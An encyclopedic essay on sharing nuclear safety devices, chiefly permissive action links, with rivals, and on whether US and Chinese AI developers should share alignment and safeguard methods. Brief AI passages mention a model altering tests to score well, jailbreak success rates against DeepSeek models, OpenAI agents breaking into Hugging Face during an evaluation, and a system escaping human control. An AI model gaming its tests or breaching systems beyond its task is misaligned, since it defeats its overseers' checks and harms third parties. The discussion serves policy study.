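# Sharing safety technology with strategic rivals, from nuclear weapon locks to alignment research

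## Nuclear weapon locks, other safety devices and alignment research

States that own a dangerous technology sometimes help a rival make its version safer, because a rival's accident can harm them too. The best-documented cases concern nuclear weapons. During and after the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union, France and Russia know-how for preventing accidental explosions and keeping warheads out of the wrong hands, but withheld its more advanced devices from China and Pakistan. Companies and governments competing to build artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly in the United States and China, now face a similar choice about whether to share their methods for keeping AI systems under control.

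"Safety technology" here means devices, methods and know-how that reduce accidents, unauthorized use or loss of control. The giver is the state or developer that shares it, and the recipient is the one offered it. Much of the nuclear history concerns the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

### Accidents and unauthorized use

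In most nuclear weapons, a shell of chemical explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or enriched uranium. Detonators fire the whole shell at almost the same instant, the explosion squeezes the core, and a chain reaction begins. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998), divide the weapon's controls into arming, fuzing, firing and safety systems. Arming readies the weapon, fuzing sets the moment of explosion, firing sends current to the detonators, and the safety system prevents these steps from happening too soon.

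An accident can defeat these controls by sending stray electricity to the detonators, which would then fire as they would in wartime. A fire or a bullet can also set off the explosive at one point. In a well-designed weapon, this should produce almost no nuclear yield, though it may scatter plutonium over the surrounding area.

The United States came close to the worse outcome in early 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two multi-megaton bombs aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), both bombs were in the "safe" position, but the force of the crash set off mechanical steps that normally had to be done by hand, and both began the fuzing sequence. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later found that three of the four fail-safe devices on one type of bomb involved had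 failed. That left one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", according to his memo, quoted on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2013). Two more B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, before the Pentagon stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

Unauthorized use involves no malfunction at all. Somebody has the weapon, wants it to explode and lacks permission: a thief, say, or a mutinous officer, or an allied air force acting on its own government's orders. Preventing accidental detonation is the business of nuclear safety. Nuclear security, as the term is used here, means preventing theft or unauthorized use, and it includes the locks. (American officials usually split it further, into physical security and "use control".)

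Accidents and unauthorized use call for different devices. A safety device has to withstand chance events such as lightning, whose likelihood engineers can estimate, while a lock has to withstand a person who may have tools, drawings and several days to work.

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes how modern American weapons are designed to prevent accidental detonation. A barrier keeps outside electricity away from the parts that can set off the weapon, and its only openings have switches called stronglinks. A stronglink closes the circuit only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which engineers choose so that no natural event is likely to produce it. An operator must supply the pattern for one stronglink, to show human intent, and the weapon does not store that pattern. The pattern for the other stronglink comes from the weapon's flight. Parts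 called weaklinks sit beside the stronglinks. The weapon needs them to detonate, and they fail early in a fire or crash. The usual example is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. The weapon should therefore become unable to detonate before heat or impact can break down the barrier.

American requirements limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal handling, and to one in a million in an accident. Engineers assume that a single stronglink fails in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so the chance that two both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This calculation holds only if the two failures are independent, which is why the stronglinks use different patterns.

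Other measures work alongside these:

- An environmental sensing device keeps a warhead inert unless it senses the conditions of a real launch or flight. For a missile that means strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration in the atmosphere. The device guards against accidents, and it also frustrates a thief who has stolen the warhead without the missile.
- Insensitive high explosive is so hard to set off by shock or heat that the chance of an accidental explosion is negligible. It weighs more and takes up more room than ordinary explosive, so designers cannot fit it into every weapon.
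- The two-person rule requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. It needs no hardware.

Devices that guard against accidents also need less secrecy than devices that guard against human adversaries. American designers have usually left the stronglink's pulse pattern unclassified, because publishing it doesn't make an accident such as a lightning strike more likely to reproduce it. They classify the workings of PALs because an adversary could use that information to try to bypass the lock.

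Both kinds of protection are in tension with the need for the weapon to work in war. The Department of Defense notes that insiders call the combined demand the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never at any other time. Every added lock or switch helps ensure "never" but makes "always" somewhat harder to guarantee, and much of the dispute over PALs was about how much harder.

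### How a permissive action link works

In one design from 1961, engineers place a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. A cable runs from the receiver to a connector near the surface. A switch in the receiver leaves a gap in the weapon's arming circuits until the right signal arrives.

To use the weapon, a crew needs an authenticated order and the unlocking code from its superiors. The crew sends the code through the connector from a portable box or, with later bombs, from the cockpit. The switch closes the gap only if the code is correct. The weapon can then be armed, but the stronglinks and the environmental sensing device still prevent it from exploding.

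The locks changed considerably over 25 years. Published descriptions differ on some details (Category C may have been only a late version of Category B), but the outline is clear enough.

| Type | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later more | Blocks a socket, a circuit or a control panel; with longer codes, two people could each hold half |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews worked from a portable box |
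| Category B | 4 digits | Control from the cockpit; crews could relock the weapon or change its code, and later models limited wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | A lockout after too many wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes for one weapon, including codes for training and for disabling it |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon, as well as locking it, after repeated wrong codes |

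The limit on wrong tries matters more than the table may suggest. Without a limit, someone who entered a guess every five seconds could try all 10,000 possible four-digit codes in about 14 hours. If a lock with a six-digit code shut down after, say, ten wrong tries, a thief's chance of guessing the code would be ten in a million, however much time the thief had.

Someone who can't guess a lock's code may be able to bypass the lock, as a car thief does by joining the wires behind the ignition. The first PALs were vulnerable to this because designers had simply attached them to the weapon's electrical circuits. Later designers buried them deeper, and some wrapped the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and looked for a way to make the weapon disable itself if anyone tampered with it. By 1964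 they had shown that this could work, and the method went into Category D and F PALs. A weapon that has disabled itself must go back to the factory for rebuilding. Some American weapons also have a separate command that lets the people guarding them disable them on purpose.

Specialists writing in the 1980s reported a belief that the later locks would prevent even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from detonating a weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot check this. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) claims less, stating that the purpose of a PAL is to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. Delay is very useful if soldiers are on their way to recover the weapon, but much less useful against a government that has seized one and can keep it.

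### Why the United States built the locks

PALs were first developed to solve a problem among allies. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear warheads in Europe for its NATO allies to carry on their own aircraft and missiles. American law required US forces to keep possession of the warheads until the president released them. At the end of that year members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, went to see how this worked. By one account they found an aircraft on a runway in Germany or Turkey with live nuclear weapons under it and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off at the first warning. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the visitors that he would shoot the pilot if he left without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot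 the bomb instead.

At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, described the arrangement as "token custody". He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and warned of a "Colonel's Revolt". France worried him most, because gunmen had just fired on President de Gaulle's car and Holifield did not know who might succeed de Gaulle. He also objected on legal grounds that possession of some weapons had in effect passed to the allies, while most of Congress still believed that the law was in force. He recalled that Agnew had proposed during the tour that Americans hold the master control to an electronic device in each weapon.

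President Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for the locks, each technically harder than the one before: to stop a single psychotic individual, to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner wrote that existing precautions went some way towards the first aim, and that the last could not be achieved until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock.

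The available equipment was crude. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock with a preset number, though some bombs would get only a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The arming plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would be kept in self-destructing safes. Wiesner offered five programmes of increasing breadth, and Kennedy chose the broadest. It covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

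The generals disliked that breadth. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that locks made sense where foreign soldiers might get hold of a weapon, but he saw mostly danger in locking weapons strictly in American custody. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and that if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons they could not fire. He warned that a device officials hurried through could leave the United States "disarmed in effect". Holifield largely agreed. His committee had visited a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris, and it had wanted locks only for the allied weapons.

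Wiesner had already replied to part of this. He thought the lock was simple enough not to make the weapon less reliable, and that any level of command could hold the numbers needed to open it. In an emergency the president could release them to the American officer beside the weapon, restoring its earlier readiness. This met Lemnitzer's objection only if someone gave the order before the telephone lines went down. The military seems to have been won over in the end because locks would let commanders keep control of weapons while spreading them widely in a crisis, which would make them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture. Officials also made a concession in the name, changing "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link" because it sounded less restrictive.

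The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) quotes President Johnson telling the public during the 1964 campaign that "complex codes and electronic devices prevent unauthorized actions". American officials also came to promote the idea in Moscow, but practice at home lagged behind. In 1974 the secretary of defense discovered that many short-range weapons still had no PAL, and as late as 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the land-based Minuteman missiles, set their launch codes to eight zeros and left them there until 1977. The Air Force later denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not quite contradict him. If Blair was right, the command got around locks it did not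 want by using a trivial code.

### Alignment research and the AI rivals

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is the nearest thing in AI to nuclear safety engineering. It is needed because developers train large AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until a model's outputs score well on a huge range of tasks, and a model can reach a high score in a way that nobody wanted. For instance, training a model to repair faulty programs may reward it for altering the tests that check them. Alignment researchers try to design training that makes this less likely, and they look for ways to detect it when it still happens. Their methods help but remain imperfect.

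Safety evaluations test AI systems for dangerous abilities and dangerous behaviour. An evaluator may measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network without human help. An evaluator may also test how the model behaves when given an opportunity, for example by leaving a password within its reach that it has no permission to use. The results guide decisions about release and safeguards. They do not provide anything like the one-in-a-million figure for a warhead, because engineers can list the fires and crashes that a bomb may meet, but nobody has such a list for a system that millions of people use for whatever they like.

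The distinction between safety and security applies reasonably well to AI. Even if a model is perfectly aligned, its developer must still stop thieves from copying its parameters and users from committing crimes with it. Alignment research is therefore only one of several kinds of AI work that count as safety technology, though it is the one most closely tied to accidents and loss of control.

As of late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, are some months behind but lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study. Companies as well as states are therefore rivals in AI, and either may give or receive safety technology, whereas in the nuclear cases a government always decided whether to share it.

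### Who bears the harm

An accidental nuclear explosion on a Soviet base would have killed Soviet citizens first, but it might also have spread fallout across borders or led commanders to believe a war had begun. An unauthorized launch could have struck an American city. Similarly, if an AI developer loses control of a system that can break into computer networks, much of the damage may fall on people in other countries who never dealt with the company.

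The owner of a dangerous system thus bears only part of the harm it may cause, but usually pays the whole cost of making it safer. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and they expect a self-interested owner to spend too little on preventing it. Suppose that an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and that a $600 million safety measure would lower its probability by one percentage point. The measure is worth $1 billion to everyone together. If the owner would bear 40 per cent of the damage, the measure is worth only $400 million to the owner, who will not buy it. If a rival would bear 30 per cent, the measure is worth $300 million to the rival, which could pay the remaining $200 million and still gain $100 million.

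## The case for giving rivals safety technology

The rival in that example pays money, but if it has already developed the safety measure, it can share its knowledge instead. Sending a few engineers to explain how a device works costs far less than $200 million. Several American specialists thought the United States should do this for other nuclear powers, including hostile ones.

Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed most American nuclear weapons, went furthest in arguing that the United States should share PALs. David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* interviewed him for an article about a secret American programme, costing almost $100 million, to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons (reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal*, 2007). The programme did not include PALs, and Agnew thought it should have.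 "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the reporters, and he named India, Pakistan, China and even Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. He called the objection that the technology was classified "nonsense".

Agnew's only condition for offering help was that a country had nuclear weapons. The United States could regret that the country had them and distrust its government, yet still prefer that no colonel there could fire one on his own. A lock doesn't stop an attack that the government orders, so Agnew's offer addressed only unauthorized use, which both governments want to prevent.

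Others had made similar proposals. In a 1971 memorandum, John Morse, a Defense Department official, argued for helping France with nuclear safety and extended the argument to "potential enemies". Dan Caldwell, a political scientist, proposed in the journal *Survival* in 1987 that the United States share PALs with other nuclear powers. Gerald Johnson, a veteran of the American weapons programme, suggested that the nuclear powers hold regular exchanges. Regular exchanges are more useful than a single briefing because weapons change, and a lock that suits one design may not suit the next. They also let the two sides' engineers get to know each other. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) lists earlier contact of this kind among the reasons the United States and the Soviet Union managed to cooperate.

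Inside the government, technical people tended to agree with Agnew. American officials debated helping Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Sanger and Broad, atomic scientists favoured sharing, while officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would be illegal. The scientists probably understood best what a lock would reveal about the warhead around it, which is a reason to give their view weight. But they were not responsible for complying with the treaties or for managing relations with Pakistan's neighbours.

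### Why a rival's accident matters to the giver

The case for sharing safety technology starts with the risk that a nuclear accident may look like an attack. If one of the Goldsboro bombs had exploded in 1961, officials in Washington would have had to work out quickly whether the Soviet Union had struck. After a Soviet accident, Soviet leaders would have had to make the same judgment about the United States, and American cities would have suffered if they guessed wrong. An unauthorized launch is even harder to interpret, because radar cannot show who ordered it.

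The country giving the technology has to fear a mistaken war, fallout, and thieves carrying a stolen weapon across a border. RAND explains the American motive for helping the Soviet Union by saying that a country may want to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety".

Advocates add that the know-how already exists and is cheap to pass on. The United States had to pay for PAL research anyway to keep control of its own weapons, and those weapons stay locked even after an American engineer explains the lock to a foreign one. Sharing only the idea may also help. If a government learns that a rival has put coded locks on its weapons and can still rely on them in war, it can use that example to answer some of its own generals, who are likely to object much as General Lemnitzer did. Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had in the past shared ideas about its safeguards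 but not the technologies themselves.

The last step in the argument is that the recipient may not develop the technology in time. The United States exploded its first nuclear device in 1945, but Kennedy did not order the locks until 1962. If the richest nuclear power took 17 years, a poorer one with a new arsenal may well take longer, and its early years may be dangerous. Pakistan had conducted its first nuclear tests only three years before the United States prepared to invade Afghanistan, and a senior American official recalled that many people then feared the Taliban would go looking for Pakistan's weapons.

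### What the help is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival has a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious accident, that such an accident would cause the giver a loss of 100 units, and that the giver's help would halve the chance. Helping would reduce the giver's expected loss from 1 unit a year (1% × 100) to 0.5 units (0.5% × 100). Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the losses from leakage and other drawbacks total less than 0.5 units a year.

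Some harms from sharing happen all at once. Suppose the engineers' explanations also teach the rival something about building better warheads, which does 3 units of harm to the giver. At 0.5 units a year, the benefit of helping takes six years to offset this harm. The giver should then share only if the rival would have taken more than six years to develop the method alone.

The 100 units could come entirely from the risk that an accident starts a nuclear war. If such a war would do the giver 10,000 units of harm and one accident in a hundred would start one, the expected harm from war is 100 units per accident. An accident at a remote Siberian base could therefore matter a great deal to someone in Chicago. But the result depends on the probability that an accident starts a war, which nobody has been able to measure.

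Critics of sharing dispute different parts of the calculation:

| Number in the example | Who disputes it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly risk of an accident | Officials who believe that the rival already guards its weapons well, as American officials said of Pakistan in 2007 | At 0.1%, the help is worth 0.05 units a year |
| 100 units of loss to the giver | Anyone who expects the damage to stay in the rival's country and thinks a mistaken war very unlikely | At 10 units, the help is worth 0.05 units a year |
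| The help halves the risk | Policymakers who feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness once it had locks | If the risk rises to 1.5%, the help costs the giver 0.5 units a year |
| Years before the rival develops the method alone | Anyone who expects the rival's engineers to manage it soon | Two years of benefit are worth 1 unit, and ten years are worth 5 |
| Leakage costs less than the benefit | Clinton administration experts who feared that PALs would improve Chinese warheads; RAND, on AI | If leakage costs more than the benefit, the giver should withhold |

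The officials who called the transfers illegal relied on American law and the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. A government that accepts their reading can't share the technology, even if these numbers are right and the benefits would far outweigh the drawbacks.

If a rival's researchers would soon discover a method themselves, the giver gains little by explaining it, but also loses little, because they would probably have discovered any secrets leaked in the process too. RAND sees some truth in this in the case of Chinese AI researchers, but replies that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

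The giver may be able to ask for more in return than a safer rival. *The IAEA Solution*, a mathematical model of competition over technologies that bring private benefits and widely shared risks, describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain can be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it, so neither needs an outside authority. In the example, the giver would receive the value of the rival's restraint as well as the 0.5 units. But in the model this is possible only under some conditions. If the rewards of being ahead are high, the size of the gap between the two sides determines whether they can avoid a race.

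### From warheads to AI

Jason Matheny applied the idea to AI in 2020 by calling for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, and he later became head of RAND. That May, he went on the podcast Eye on AI (2020) to discuss his work for the commission, which concerned cooperation with allies. The history of PALs also began with cooperation between allies.

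The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* in the commission's 2021 final report warned that unchecked use of such weapons around the world could lead to unintended escalation. It told the government to "double down" on features that, much like a lock, would keep unauthorized people from using or reprogramming the weapons. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024), a study of when states share nuclear safety technology, says the full report also favoured sharing such features with Russia and China.

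NSCAI made a similar argument that a rival may not develop safety technology in time. It found little evidence that America's competitors had procedures as rigorous as America's for making autonomous weapons safe, though militaries rarely publish such procedures, so the lack of evidence may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. NSCAI also wanted American officials to use talks with Russia and China to explain how unsafe systems could start a conflict by accident and why such systems need thorough testing. Such general advice would reveal almost nothing about American weapons.

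More recent versions of the argument go beyond weapons to the AI models that companies sell or give away. Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) make the fullest case in their *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They recall that at the height of the Cold War, American scientists told the Soviet Union about ways to prevent unauthorized nuclear use. They write that someone who uses an AI model to design a dangerous pathogen or attack a power grid threatens both the United States and China, whether that person lives in "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". They conclude that a narrow, stable dialogue on such risks is in both countries' "selfish interests".

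Knight and Singer support this with American government research on models from DeepSeek. One of them, R1-0528, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. A gap that wide suggests that better safeguards could cut the risk by much more than half. However, DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Help with safeguards would therefore protect mainly against people who use DeepSeek's own service or lack the skill to alter the model, and they are probably not the people most likely to build a pathogen.

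Chinese institutions are also doing more of this work themselves. Knight and Singer write that China lacks the American infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, but they also report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 large language models in seven areas of risk in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of the models. As China does more of this work, American help can bring fewer years of benefit, but the two sides also have more to exchange.

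Knight and Singer propose sharing mostly methods. They want the two countries to discuss how to organise red teams (groups that attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses) and how to test safely whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. The countries would also discuss filters and other safeguards outside the model. Each side would keep its particular attack techniques and its models' inner workings to itself, so the proposal is much more cautious than Agnew's.

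None of these arguments depends much on trust. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du (2026), in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, published by the University of Technology Sydney, write that the United States can benefit from cooperating on safety without trusting China, sharing its own most advanced models or slowing down. Jake Sullivan (2026), President Biden's national security adviser, similarly argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither side can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest dangers.

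### Which AI failures would cross borders

Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in 2023. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) opens with a passage from the declaration that describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Many other AI risks are mostly domestic. If a Chinese hospital's AI system misreads X-rays, Chinese patients suffer, and an American government acting purely from self-interest has little reason to help. The shared-harm argument applies only to failures that spread to other countries or that another government could mistake for an attack.

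An AI system that can break into computer networks could do both if people lost control of it. It might get into software that companies around the world use and spread from there. If it had started in a Chinese laboratory, investigators in Washington might trace the intrusions to Chinese computers and have no quick way to tell a runaway program from a military operation. Zhang and Du say both countries have an interest in containing AI cyber incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains.

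Failures of autonomous weapons resemble nuclear accidents in another way. If a software fault makes a drone fire across a disputed border, the physical damage may be small, but the other side has to decide whether the strike was deliberate. RAND lists such failures among the risks that may require cooperation, along with dangerous biotechnology and large accidents involving AI systems embedded in the world economy. An AI-assisted pathogen would be more like a stolen warhead than an accidental explosion, because a person would have chosen to cause the harm. The infection could also spread to countries the attacker had not targeted. The extreme case is a system that permanently escapes human control. Its origin would matter little, so each country would have nearly as much reason to prevent the failure in a rival's laboratory as in its own.

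The danger can also come from the American side. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chinese companies publish many of their models there. Zhang and Du cite the incident as a sign that models are getting harder to isolate from the outside world. Agnew's reasoning about Pakistan implies that China has an interest in helping American companies control their systems.

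## The case for withholding it

The officials who kept American locks from Pakistan could accept everything Agnew said about a colonel acting alone and still object. They did not want Pakistan's weapons to be unsafe, but helping a country secure its weapons also changes what governments do. The recipient may take more risks with its weapons, and countries without the bomb may change their expectations of how the United States would treat them if they built one. The engineers who explain the lock may also reveal more than they intend.

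### A signal to the next nuclear state

If the United States condemns and sanctions a new nuclear state, then sends engineers to make its weapons safer, other governments considering nuclear weapons may conclude that the punishment is temporary and that help follows. Lewis Dunn, an arms control specialist, and Peter Feaver, a political scientist, both raised this objection. Prestige adds to the problem, because countries build the bomb partly for status, and a visit from American weapon engineers is a form of recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, updated in 2005, reports that some analysts thought any assistance would suggest acceptance of the two countries' weapons.

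Four American military officers on a fellowship at Harvard replied in detail in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They point out that a nuclear programme takes an enormous investment, which a government makes for its own security long before anyone offers it a lock. Help that arrives after the weapons exist can't have caused them. This is a good answer for the country that receives the help, but the objection is mainly about countries still deciding whether to build weapons. Even there, it is hard to imagine a government building a bomb because it hoped for safety advice. The prospect of early acceptance would be one of many considerations, and probably a small one.

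Congress tried to separate help from recognition. A law for fiscal year 2003 made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan to protect their nuclear devices from theft and accidental use. The legislators who settled the final text added that talks on such protection would not recognise either country as a nuclear-weapon state. Other governments may still give the help more weight than that disclaimer.

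Washington has also been sending stronger signals that it might tolerate nuclear proliferation than advice about locks would send. *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes renewed discussion since Donald Trump's first administration of letting certain allies acquire nuclear weapons, or even helping them do so. If the United States did that, advising a rival on locks would add very little to the signal.

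Withholding nuclear technology makes new arsenals rarer, but it also tends to make them more dangerous. Feaver (2014) observes in *Proliferation theory and nonproliferation practice* that the non-proliferation regime, the treaties and export controls that keep nuclear technology from spreading, forces countries that defy it to work in great secrecy and with minimal testing. Engineers who can hardly test a weapon will find it difficult to learn how it behaves in a fire.

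### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, built a series of formal models around this dilemma. The players are the United States and a country that is acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States can do one of three things:

- condemn the programme and uphold the regime, hoping to persuade the country to give up its weapons;
- strike, so that the country cannot join the nuclear club;
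- assist, which means conceding that prevention has failed and helping to make the arsenal safer.

Feaver and Niou argue that the right choice depends partly on American preferences. A "purist" United States puts stopping the spread of nuclear weapons first, whereas a "pragmatist" one will settle for safer weapons if it can't stop the spread. The choice also depends on the other country's size, its friendliness towards the United States, its appetite for risk, and which of four phases it has reached: before it has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, or after full deployment.

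These factors explain why help to an established great power is easier to justify than help to a small newcomer. By the 1960s the Soviet Union was large and had deployed its weapons. A strike would have started a nuclear war, and condemnation would not have persuaded Moscow to disarm, so even a purist gave up almost nothing by helping. Pressure or an attack might still work against a small country that has just built its first device, and offering help means giving up on both. Unfortunately, the country's weapons are likely to be crudest and its officers least experienced at this stage.

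Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a special case and analyse it as a signalling game, in which a player knows something about itself, called its type, that the other player can only infer from its moves. North Korea can't be sure whether it faces an American government that would really attack. It prefers an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone) in which the United States never attacks, whatever the American type, while the United States prefers one in which North Korea never deploys its weapons, whatever the North Korean type.

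Some invented numbers show how help can upset this. Suppose that deploying an arsenal is worth 10 units to North Korea if the United States doesn't attack and −40 if it does. If *p* is the probability of an attack, deploying is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, so North Korea expects to gain only if it thinks *p* is below 20 per cent. If its estimate is 30 per cent, it expects to lose 5 units and holds back. Then the United States gives locks to some other small enemy. North Korea concludes that it is probably dealing with a pragmatist, lowers its estimate to 10 per cent, expects to gain 5 units, and deploys.

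This is the signalling objection in its most precise form, and it requires a lot. The threat of attack must be believable in the first place, and a single act of assistance must substantially change how likely an attack seems. If North Korea already thought an attack very unlikely, help to someone else would make no difference. Withholding help also did not stop North Korea from testing its first nuclear device in 2006.

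### What the law forbids

The law also distinguishes between established powers and newcomers. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". It also bars them from "in any way" assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons, or control over them.

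Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. Pakistan, which first tested in 1998, is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its arsenal. The wider prohibition therefore covers American help to Pakistan but not to Russia or China.

Officials and scholars disagreed about whether helping with a lock means helping to "manufacture" a weapon. Stephen Miller, who directed Harvard's International Security Program, thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred sharing nuclear weapons information or technology with any state that acquired such weapons after the treaty's cut-off date, even if the only motive was safety. Frketic and colleagues quote him and disagree. They argue that the treaty exists to stop weapons from spreading, while a lock goes on a weapon that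 already exists. They cite a July 1968 letter in which Secretary of State Dean Rusk described the treaty's purpose to the president in the same way. They interpret the treaty's language on "control" as a ban on help that makes weapons easier to use, whereas a lock makes unauthorized use harder.

The way supporters of sharing read "control" seems reasonable. A country that built its own warheads already controls them, so an American lock would not transfer that control. "Manufacture" is a harder word for their argument, because a country does not stop building warheads after its first test. If American engineers explain how to fit a lock deep inside a warhead, they are helping to design the next one. Helping to fence a storage site does not raise this problem, and some of the disagreement probably arose because people had different kinds of help in mind.

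American law is stricter about information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited the transfer of nuclear information or materials to any other state, with severe penalties. The ban applied to Britain too, although its scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee protested to President Truman. Congress later loosened the rules twice, each time for allies and not for rivals. In 1954 it let allies receive certain information about the effects and characteristics of nuclear weapons, and in 1958 it let them receive "Restricted Data", which includes information about design and fabrication.

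The officers tried to get around this by citing a 1994 law on arms exports, which requires officials to consider whether an export would feed an arms race or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. They reasoned that safety help would do neither. But a test for export licences does not lift the secrecy on warhead designs. Their better argument was that Congress could amend the secrecy law, as it had already done for allies. The treaty is much harder to change, since an amendment needs the votes of a majority of its members, including every nuclear-weapon state among them.

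According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules in place by 2005 mainly allowed for helping India and Pakistan protect nuclear material and keep their specialists employed. Helping them secure the weapons themselves was much less feasible.

### Locks and readiness

A government without good locks can protect a nuclear weapon by keeping the core in one guarded building and the rest in another, so that a thief or a mutinous officer would have to raid both. But putting the weapon together takes time, which is a serious drawback in war. Once the government has a lock it trusts, it can assemble the weapon, send it to a unit in the field and keep it on alert. Feaver made this argument in 1991, and the American record gives it some support. The US military accepted PALs partly because locks would let commanders spread weapons widely in a crisis.

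Frketic and colleagues, who favour assistance, concede that this trade-off between safety and readiness is its most widely recognised drawback. Pakistan would be strongly tempted to move warheads forward. The Congressional Research Service notes that it plans for first use of nuclear weapons and has weaker conventional forces than India. Pakistan also fears a pre-emptive strike, and keeping weapons at a few well-guarded sites protects them from thieves but makes them easier for an enemy to destroy.

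Whether locks do more good than harm depends on what the recipient would have done without them. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident or theft is 1 in 1,000 if the weapons stay in storage, 10 in 1,000 if the country deploys them without locks, and 4 in 1,000 if it deploys them with locks. Locks then reduce the risk from 10 to 4 in 1,000 for a country that would have deployed anyway, but raise it from 1 to 4 in 1,000 for a country that deploys only because it has them. If the recipient is certain to deploy once it has locks, the giver should help only if the chance that it would have deployed without them is more than one in three, the point at which the expected risk without locks is also 4 in 1,000 (1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4).

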